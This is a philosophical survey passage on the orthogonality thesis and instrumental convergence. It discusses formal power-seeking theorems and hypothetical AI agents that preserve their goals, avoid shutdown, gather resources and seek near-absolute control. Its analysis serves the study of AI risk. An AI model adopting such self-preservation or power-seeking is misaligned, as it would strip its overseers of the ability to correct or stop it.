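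This would block the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs bring the corresponding motives. But Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he gives three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate.

- The agent has standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs. The machine might feel some pull to stop building and carry on anyway.
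- The agent never acquires the beliefs, because even unlimited intelligence does not guarantee that it will.
- The agent is so alien that it contains nothing like human beliefs and desires, and its builders could still direct it at any goal.

An opponent can reject each of these arguments. Someone who thinks moral insight overrides every other desire will reject the appeal to standing desires, and someone who thinks moral insight is part of understanding the world will deny that a vast intelligence could lack it. An opponent can also deny that anyone could build the alien agent, since Bostrom says only that the thesis would hold if somebody could.

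Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to defend. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be intelligent by his definition. Similarly, an agent might plan very well but lack whatever further faculty it needs to grasp moral facts.

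Armstrong tries to show how someone could give an intelligent agent an arbitrary goal. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to maximise whatever reward it receives. One can tie the reward to any measurable goal, and AIXI will plan equally well for each. AIXI cannot exist, because it needs unlimited computing power. But we can imagine giving an agent like it some goal $G$ and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue $G$. If the designer could succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the designer isn't. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible for every goal has to say that, for some goal, even a designer with unlimited intelligence and time must fail, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce the machine either.

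He also describes a less exotic construction. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. (Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would be roughly this kind of system.) They then connect it to an agent of human ability with goal $G$. The agent asks the oracle what would follow from each of its options and picks the one that serves $G$ best. Together, the agent and the oracle are a superintelligence with goal $G$. Every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions, so anyone who rejects the thesis must explain why this skill would disappear when the goal changes.

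Armstrong's constructions have two weak points. One is that a reward signal is not the same as a goal about the world. A system that earns reward when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs. Armstrong limits his argument to measurable goals and puts aside the difficulty of measuring them. The other is the neutrality of the oracle. Perhaps a mind can pass a certain level only by learning to solve deep philosophical problems, and perhaps that same ability settles what is worth wanting. I know of no evidence for this, but

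 Armstrong's constructions do not rule it out.

Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligences built by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Builders who want $G$ will do everything they can to stop their machine drifting away from it, and immoral builders would design a machine that ignores morality. For the machines' goals to converge anyway, all these builders would have to fail, including those who anticipated the problem. Armstrong grants that this argument is less effective against the more modest claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. He claims only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of machines people could build, not that he has proved his thesis for them. Leonard Dung is similarly cautious in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* He mostly answers objections, and offers only tentative positive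 reasons to expect the thesis to hold for a superintelligence built by methods close to today's machine learning.

### Moral truths that would move any mind

Any mathematicians, whatever their bodies and histories, would presumably discover that there is no largest prime number. If moral truths can be discovered in the same way, a vast intelligence might discover them too. And if fully understanding that an act is wrong always moves one to avoid it, the discovery would change what the intelligence wants. The explorers could then infer little about its present goal from its original one. A machine built to make towers could come to see that towers don't matter, much as people sometimes realize that the money they spent their lives pursuing didn't matter.

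Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) describes one way high intelligence could restrict an agent's goals. Even followers of Hume agree that a rational agent wants knowledge, since knowledge helps with almost any goal. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe fully might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or a reason why anything exists, and that discovery might transform the desires of every rational agent that made it. Humans don't yet understand the universe well enough to be confident that it contains no such thing. An agent's habit of preserving its goals might not prevent this change, because an agent that can reprogram itself could alter its motives far more thoroughly than a human can.

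The argument that sufficient intelligence leads to moral goals needs three premises, which Olle Häggström (2021) separates in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström calls their conjunction the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave the first premise a probability of 70 per cent, and each of the others 70 per cent on the supposition that the earlier ones are true, should give the conjunction about 34 per cent, which is still far from negligible. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives humans and AI only a "decent chance" of agreeing on values if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, because it remains unclear how anyone discovers moral truths.

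Some followers of Immanuel Kant argue that simply being an agent with a consistent policy already commits one to ethics. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied that a thoroughly consistent Caligula could try to maximise suffering, and it is hard to find a contradiction in his plans.

Even if convergence happened, it might be bad for humans. The Oxford University Press essay warns that superintelligences might find a purpose to which people are irrelevant, and that a machine designed to be friendly might reluctantly set its makers aside. Häggström considers the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that objectively matters. A superintelligence would then have moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. The explorers could infer that the machine wants what is truly good, but they would still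 have to find out what that is.

### From paperclips to ethics

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on moral truths. He starts with the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and asks what counts as a paperclip. It is unclear whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper, or an ordinary clip that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to work out for itself what its goal is.

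Petersen argues that a machine could learn its final goals by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together. The obvious objection is that the machine needs some standard to correct a goal, and meeting that standard then seems to have been its real final goal all along. Petersen replies that coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He then argues from coherence to ethics in four steps.

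1. A coherent plan has to hold together over time. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when the day comes she will want to cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant that carries on its goal. The machine should therefore plan for its successors as it would for itself.
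3. The machine is in turn a successor of its designers. To learn the details of its own goal, it should look at what they wanted, and people want paperclips that they can use.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everybody else's either. The machine ends up looking for coherence among the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

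The starting point fails for simple goals, as Petersen concedes. A programmer could perhaps specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, and that might be enough to drive a superintelligence. Calculating digits of pi needs even less interpretation. The third step is the easiest to reject, because the machine could know exactly what its designers intended and not care. Humans understand that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to offspring, yet they use contraception. One can also reject the fourth step, since coherence requires the machine's own goals to fit with one another, not with a stranger's. If the machine is unsure whether staples count as paperclips, it can pick the definition that is easiest to apply.

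Petersen estimates a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, and says that his argument as a whole is considerably less plausible than its individual steps. Even so, his questions about paperclips are a problem for the view that a final goal is fully specified before intelligence is applied to it. A goal such as "build towers" leaves many details open, and the machine will settle them by reasoning.

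### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". To escape human control, an AI would need more of the general intelligence that humans have. The second premise holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

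Müller and Cannon then try to use the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If it is general intelligence, the claim about goals looks doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. If it is instrumental intelligence, they ask how the system would ever become dangerous. A program that plays Go has no information about anything outside the board. To realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, it has to consider the wider situation. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that can do this should stop before it realises that some things are more important than winning at Go.

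Häggström answers that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone would not reduce its wins, the system will correctly conclude that it would not be bad. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the system may agree that it is bad and not care. He sees no need for a second kind of intelligence, because all the reasoning serves some goal.

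He uses the same idea to explain why the system would rarely change its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its present goal will usually lead to more. One exception is if a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

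I think that Häggström wins on the charge of ambiguity.

Learning more about its situation doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to prefer another goal. Häggström's explanation of why goals stay fixed is less secure. It starts from an agent that already has one definite final goal and judges all the alternatives by it. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because believers in moral convergence deny that such stable goals are possible. He also suspects that humans change their aims so easily because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. The explorers can't yet know whether the machine is more like the paperclip maximiser or humans in this respect.

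### The oblique position

Goals might also shift as intelligence grows without all arriving at the same place. Jessica Taylor defends this view in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She begins with a distinction that Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, draws between a weak form of the thesis and a strong one. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form is that creating an agent with a particular goal involves no extra difficulty beyond the difficulty of computing how to achieve that goal. Taylor interprets the strong form in terms of the length of the agent's code:

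$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c$$

Here $K$ is program length, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and $c$ is a constant. If this were right, the programs for a tower-builder and an equally intelligent calculator of pi would differ in length only by the difference between their goals. Anyone who weights agents by simplicity would then assign the two goals the same ratio of probabilities at every level of intelligence.

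Taylor rejects the strong form, partly because a mind and its goals can share code. A mind that already contains tools for handling abstract mathematical structures needs fewer extra instructions to value such structures than a mind without those tools.

Taylor's argument from changing concepts is more persuasive. An agent has to express its goal in terms of the things it thinks exist, and its view of what exists changes as it learns. Suppose the makers told the machine to build solid towers, and it later learns that matter is mostly empty space. It needs some way to translate "solid" into its new physics, and several translations may fit the old usage equally well. She knows of no satisfactory general method for this and doubts that there is one.

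She also points out that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices. Suppose one machine assigns a moonquake a probability of 1/3. It values a low tower at 9 if there is a quake and 3 if there isn't, and a high tower at 0 and 6. Another machine assigns a quake a probability of 1/2, and values the low tower at 6 and 4 and the high tower at 0 and 8. Both calculate an expected value of 5 for the low tower and 4 for the high one, so both build the low one. Taylor argues that since beliefs depend on intelligence, and beliefs and values are hard to separate, values probably depend on intelligence too.

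She considers this one of her weaker arguments. One objection is that two descriptions can fit the same choices even when only one matches what is inside the machine. If the builders wrote the utility function into a separate file, the machine's values are stored separately, and as Armstrong notes, the builders could replace that function with another. But the argument from changing concepts would still apply, because the machine has to interpret whatever is in the file.

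Taylor also rejects the opposite extreme, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, because she thinks ideal reasoning leaves some things open, including the utility function. She guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off" from full convergence, but adds that it is unclear what this number measures. The researcher Wei Dai comments that the practical stakes are unchanged if different superintelligences can still end up with different values.

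*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Taylor and rejects any absolute separation of intelligence and values on biological grounds. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to meet the needs of organisms, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to have certain values, but a weaker reason to think that minds with other values are impossible, since a designer might use a way of learning for a purpose other than the one it evolved for.

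### From possible goals to probable ones

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves through the space of all goals as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could stop almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, every path ends at the same place. There could also be a moderate number of stopping points, each reached by goals that start near it. Nobody has shown which of these possibilities is correct.

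This leaves the explorers with a very long list of possible goals, including ones about towers, sand grains, digits of pi, the welfare of the machine's makers and the true good, if there is one. They can rule out goals too complicated for the machine to use, and probably any urgent goal of becoming less intelligent, since the machine would have had plenty of time to act on it.

The word "orthogonal" can suggest that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, which would mean that

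$$P(g \mid \text{high intelligence}) = P(g)$$

for every goal $g$. The thesis does not imply this. Suppose that half of all goal-directed systems in the galaxy want to build towers for their own sake, but only one in a million of the highly intelligent ones does. Tower-building and high intelligence can obviously go together, because some systems combine them, yet learning that a system is highly intelligent should make an observer almost certain that it doesn't want towers for their own sake. The proportions could just as well be the other way round.

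The explorer could therefore be right that towers are too trivial for such a clever machine. But to defend her view, she would need evidence about which goals highly intelligent systems tend to acquire, and those goals depend on how such systems come into existence.

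## What can be predicted whatever the final goals are

The explorers have no evidence yet about how the machine came into existence, but they may be able to predict some of its behaviour without it. The machine needs energy to move rock if it wants towers, and to run its computers if it wants digits of pi, so they can expect it to gather energy in either case. Bostrom calls this overlap between the means to different ends "instrumental convergence". Most of the formal work on it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which is a substantial assumption.

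### Drives and their exceptions

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He expects such a system to try to understand its own workings and improve them. It will also clarify its goals, express them as a utility function and protect that function from modification. Finally, it will avoid harm to itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He remarks that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

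The published version of the paper, Omohundro (2008), opens with a harmless-sounding example, a chess-playing robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that the robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Making copies of itself and spreading them out would protect it against a local disaster. Even with copies, it would have a reason to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of theirs.

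Bostrom has a similar list of five convergent goals, with exceptions to most of them. One of the goals is self-preservation. Most goals extend into the future, and an agent can work on them then if it still exists, so even an agent that places no value on its own survival usually has a reason to survive. The reason is weaker if something else can do the work. For example, a tower-builder loses little by being scrapped if it has already made a reliable successor.

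Another predictable aim is keeping one's final goals. A machine that wants towers can expect more of them if it still wants towers next year. But if potential partners can inspect its goals, they may deal only with an agent that values keeping promises for its own sake, and the machine may benefit from adopting that value. It might also change its goals because others care what they are, or because it wants to become, say, compassionate. Or it might delete part of a complicated utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision.

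Better cognition improves decisions, but Bostrom notes that it uses resources, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. But an agent with no rivals might not develop a technology because it would never use it, because its final goals forbid it, or because the technology would be dangerous if the agent ever lost control.

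Resources are useful for almost any goal, including those that look modest. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra material to check that it really has 32, as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build defences and computers. Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that have no easy way of gathering resources or whose rivals have already taken them.

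### Two doubts about the informal argument

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the argument for goal preservation, on the grounds that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. For example, a machine that has stopped wanting towers no longer has a goal that it fails to pursue by not building them.

This may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't settle what the machine would do while it still wants towers. It may judge any change of goal by how many towers it expects to result, just as Häggström's paperclip maximiser counts paperclips. The dispute is about whether a capable agent has to choose in that way.

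The other doubt is about what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this. Bostrom speaks of raising the agent's chances of realising its goal. That works for 400 towers, but a machine that wants as many digits of pi as possible never finishes, so it is unclear what its chance of success would be. Expected utility avoids this difficulty by measuring how well the agent does. It also lets us ask how many goals favour a given choice.

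### One outcome against several

Suppose the machine can shut down for good and leave the plain as it is, or it can keep running and then cover the plain with towers, dishes or domes, whichever it likes best. The explorers don't know how it values these four outcomes, so they treat the utilities as independent random draws, each uniform between 0 and 1. The machine will shut down only if the plain as it stands has the highest utility of the four, and each outcome is equally likely to be the highest. The probability that it keeps running is therefore 3/4. With one fixed outcome on one side and a free choice among $k$ others on the other,

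$$P(\text{prefers the free choice}) = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

which is 75 per cent for $k = 3$, 90 per cent for $k = 9$ and 99 per cent for $k = 99$. Only the order of the utilities matters here. The result holds for any distribution that treats the outcomes alike and makes ties impossible.

The probability drops if the choice is risky. Suppose that trying to keep running fails with probability $q$, and that failure has a utility of 0. The average utility of the best of $k$ uniform draws is $k/(k+1)$, and the chance that the fixed outcome is worth less than some number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. So the probability that the machine takes the risk is

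$$(1-q)\,\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With three options and an even chance of failure, this is 37.5 per cent. It stays below 50 per cent however many options there are. Unlike the earlier result, this one depends on the uniform distribution.

Both results also depend on how the explorers count outcomes. If they distinguish 97 colours of tower, $k$ becomes 99 and the machine is almost certain to keep running. If they treat everything it could build as a single outcome, $k$ is 1 and the probability falls to one half. Norton's puzzle about ignorance therefore arises here too, as it does for every result that relies on counting.

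### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extends this kind of reasoning to agents that act over many steps. It uses Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states and in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent follows an optimal policy, which earns the highest possible total reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient.

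Their main example has eight states. The agent starts in a hallway, where it can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never return to the hallway. Each room has an entrance and two corners. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner forever or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower corner, and if it visits the upper one, it has to return on the next step.

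The argument that going right is usually at least as good as going left has four steps.

1. For each policy, list how often the agent visits each state, giving less weight to later visits. These lists are the agent's options.
2. Relabel the states by swapping every state in the left-hand room with its counterpart on the right. Each option on the left turns into an option on the right. There is also an option on the right with no counterpart, which is to stay in the upper corner.
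3. Take any reward function that makes going left strictly better, and move the rewards between rooms using the same swap. Going right is now strictly better.
4. Every reward function that favours left therefore pairs up with a different one that favours right, so right can't have fewer.

The word "most" has a special meaning in these theorems. Take any reward function $R$ and consider all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. Right is better for "most" reward functions if, whatever $R$ the count starts from,

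$$\#\{\text{shuffles favouring right}\} \;\ge\; \#\{\text{shuffles favouring left}\}$$

This can be a very weak claim. Suppose $R$ gives one point in one of the eight states and nothing in the others. Going left is best in the three cases where the point is in the left-hand room, and going right is best in another three, so left and right tie. Shutting down is best in one case, and the choice makes no difference in the remaining case, where the point is in the hallway.

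If the point is a penalty instead, going right is better for two of its possible locations and going left is better for one. Going right is better if the penalty is at the left-hand entrance or in the lower left-hand corner, since an agent in that room can't avoid either. Going left is better only if the penalty is at the right-hand entrance, because an agent on the right can always stay in the corner without the penalty.

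Turner and colleagues also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging, over reward functions, the best the agent could do from a state:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

- $s$ is the state in which the agent finds itself.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn from there.
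- $R(s)$ is the reward for already being there, which they subtract because the agent has no control over it.
- $\mathbb{E}_R$ is an average over the reward functions that the agent might have.
- The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

With independent uniform rewards, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only that one state's reward. A corner of the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For a very patient agent, the lower left-hand corner is in between, at 7/12.

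Another of their theorems concerns agents that maximize only their average reward in the long run. For most reward functions, such an agent will avoid ending in any particular final state if it could reach several others. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. For most ways of rewarding the game's states, including ones unrelated to the normal score, the best policy therefore avoids dying immediately. Since shutdown is often a single state that the agent can never leave, Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to avoid it.

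The definition of power doesn't by itself imply that agents will tend to seek it. In one of their examples, one road leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet an agent with random rewards takes the second road two times in three. The first road gives access to one more destination but takes longer to reach the others. Even when an agent can gain power, going straight to what it wants may be faster.

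The theorems apply to the machine on the moon only if it behaves optimally in a finite world whose state it can fully observe. Its goal must be a discounted sum of rewards, and the options on one side must contain an exact relabelled copy of those on the other. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also point out that having an option differs from knowing how to use it. There is a policy under which a person picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. A machine could therefore prefer two options it understands to a room full of options it has no realistic way of finding.

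### Power as a wider range of lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney drops some of these assumptions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent moves through a decision tree in which its own choices alternate with chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Every strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent can rank the outcomes in any way, and its goal need not be a sum of rewards.

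A random agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a distribution that favours no outcome over another. Tarsney states three conditions on that distribution.

- It is *symmetric*: if two outcomes swap utilities, the result is exactly as likely as before.
- It is *regular*: it doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since an agent like that would have no goals.

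He does not assume that utilities are independent or evenly spread. His conclusions have to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions, which makes them harder to prove but more useful to someone who doesn't know which distribution is right.

He then defines four senses in which option A can give an agent more power than option B and proves a result about each.

| Sense of "more power" | When A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
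|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery available under B is available under A, along with others | Is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | Every lottery available under B is available under A, along with every slight variation on it | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after a relabelling of the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after a relabelling of the outcomes | Is more likely to choose A |

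Under inclusion, an agent with A can do anything it would have done with B, so it never has a reason to prefer B, and for some utility functions it does strictly better with A. Under interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes does strictly better with A, because it can take its favourite lottery under B and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Relabelling weakens both results. Suppose there are three lotteries, each giving domes with probability 1/6. Option B is a lottery that gives towers with probability 1/2 and dishes with probability 1/3. Option A is a choice between the other two lotteries, one giving towers 1/3 and dishes 1/2, and the other giving towers 1/6 and dishes 2/3. If the explorers swap the labels "towers" and "dishes" in B, A includes everything in B and more. But an agent that prefers towers to dishes will choose B, and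 one that prefers dishes to towers will choose A, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either. A's extra lottery doesn't change this, because it only raises the chance of dishes, and agents that prefer dishes would choose A anyway.

Tarsney uses inclusion and interiority to support parts of Bostrom's list. A machine that stays in operation can usually do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. By surviving, it therefore keeps the lottery that destruction would give and gains others. The same reasoning applies to free information, because an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't. The case for resources is weaker, because the claim that more energy or money helps with every possible end involves some idealisation. Interiority also implies that a random agent would accept at least a small risk to gain power, but it doesn't determine how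 large a risk.

These results apply only when one option gives the agent everything the other does. That is rare, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, building a power station on the plain uses up ground where the machine could have put towers.

### Why ignorance gives no complete ranking

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options so that a random agent is always more likely to choose the one with more power. His proof compares two kinds of influence, and four outcomes are enough to illustrate it.

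The first option lets the machine remove one of the four outcomes, leaving each of the other three with probability 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with probability 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent gives three of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0, while a hard-to-please agent gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest a utility of 0.

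| Agent | Expected utility of removing one | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent removes the only bad outcome, so it is certain to be satisfied. If it boosted a good outcome instead, the bad one would still have a one in six chance of happening. The hard-to-please agent boosts the only good outcome to a one in two chance, because removing a bad outcome would leave the good one with only a one in three chance.

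Suppose that almost all random agents are easily pleased, and that each outcome is equally likely to be the one an agent dislikes. This distribution favours no outcome, and it meets the regularity condition if a small probability is spread over all other utility functions. These agents nearly always prefer removal. A distribution in which almost all agents are hard to please can meet the same conditions, but those agents nearly always prefer boosting. No single ranking of removal and boosting, even a tie, is right for both distributions. The explorers therefore need to know how the machine's utilities are spread out, even if they have no idea which outcomes it prefers.

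Going back to independent uniform utilities would not let the explorers avoid this. Removal is better than boosting when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest together, and under the uniform distribution this happens half the time. But if the explorers square every utility, boosting is more likely to be better, even though the outcomes stay in the same order and the distribution still favours none of them. If they take square roots instead, removal is more likely to be better. The explorers don't know enough to choose one scale over another, so the even odds come from the uniform distribution and not from anything they know about the machine.

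The choice between one outcome and several others did not have this problem, because squaring the utilities doesn't change which outcome is best. The answer was still $k/(k+1)$. Predictions that depend only on how outcomes are ranked require much less knowledge than predictions that depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

### Near-absolute power

An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so it doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of influence. In the example with four outcomes, both types of agent would get an expected utility of 1. No agent can do better than getting its favourite outcome for certain, so every expected-utility maximiser ranks absolute power at least as high as any alternative.

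Real agents could at best come close to absolute power, but Tarsney points out that expected utility changes smoothly as probabilities change, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose the machine can give any outcome it chooses a probability of 97 per cent, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent then gets an expected utility of 0.97, well above the 1/2 it gets from boosting. The easily pleased agent gets 0.99, which is less than the 1 it gets from removing the outcome it dislikes. Near-absolute power therefore isn't attractive to an agent that can already be sure of something it is happy with, and it may not be worth having if it is very hard to get.

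Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a realistic chance of almost complete control. It may be much less useful in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. The machine on the moon has no visible rivals, but the explorers don't know whether it has any elsewhere or suspects that it does.

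Tarsney also considers an agent that finds seeking power inherently undesirable. If such an aversion is possible and can be arbitrarily strong, no prediction about power can be certain. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think an aversion more likely than an attraction, so he suspects that a tendency towards power would remain.

### How strong are the biases?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose and finds several biases. One is towards keeping its present desires, which supports part of Bostrom's list. Another is towards choices that leave less to chance.

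The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose the machine can have towers for certain, dishes for certain, or a coin toss between domes and pyramids, and the four utilities are again independent and uniform. The expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of domes and pyramids. An average is less likely than a single draw to be very high, so the coin toss is less likely to be the best option. The machine chooses it about 29 per cent of the time and each certain outcome about 35 per cent of the time, a difference too small to predict much from.

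In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers whether an agent would seek power by taking an early action that gives it more choices later. More plans begin with that action than with the alternatives, so the best plan is more likely to be one of them. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes them less likely to be best and so counts against seeking power. Gallow has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case.

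Tarsney gets firmer results because he compares options where one gives the agent everything the other does. Gallow's objection is about the far more common choices where gaining power means giving something up or running a risk. For these, the explorers can infer only a weak tendency, whose direction may depend on details they don't have. A weak tendency may still matter a great deal in practice. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

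### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows much about what agents will do. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

- *Goal realization*: some things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
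- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth what the agent would have to give up for it. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even people who pursue money or power rarely want to rule the world, partly because it doesn't appeal to them.

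This shows that an agent that finds power useful won't necessarily pursue it regardless of the consequences, but it doesn't show that an unknown agent would hold back. Thorstad's restraint comes from values that the explorers have no grounds to assume the machine has or lacks. Whether the machine would go to extremes depends on how much power it could use for its goal, what else it cares about and what it would have to give up, none of which can be inferred from the usefulness of power.

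Thorstad's objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues are more specific. One is that avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an agent would disempower humanity. If an agent already had a goal that would lead it to do so, avoiding shutdown would make it harder to stop. But the theorems are equally compatible with an agent that avoids shutdown so that it can keep saving whales.

He also shows how easily someone could change what the theorems predict. In his "Dreamland" example, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave. Everything it does there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that favoured the right-hand room over the left then implies that going to Dreamland is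 at least as good as entering either room for "most" reward functions.

If this conclusion were right, we could make a dangerous agent harmless just by telling it about Dreamland. It is more natural to think that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them about equally. If so, the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want, and the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't show that agents will avoid it. The same problem came up when the explorers counted 97 colours of tower as separate outcomes.

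Dreamland is a serious problem for any argument that relies on relabelling, including Tarsney's two permuted senses of power, but it doesn't affect inclusion or interiority. An agent in Dreamland can't do what it could have done in the rooms, so neither choice includes the other. The proofs for inclusion and interiority also don't use the symmetry condition, so they don't depend on treating a red tower and a blue tower as unrelated outcomes.

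Thorstad also objects to shuffling rewards because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to become a criminal. How likely an agent is to have certain values depends on how it acquired them.

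That is a good reason not to treat the count as a probability when we know something about the agent's upbringing or training. It is less reassuring about the machine on the moon, because the explorers know nothing about its makers. They can't explain why it was unlikely to end up with the swapped values, as Thorstad can in his own case.

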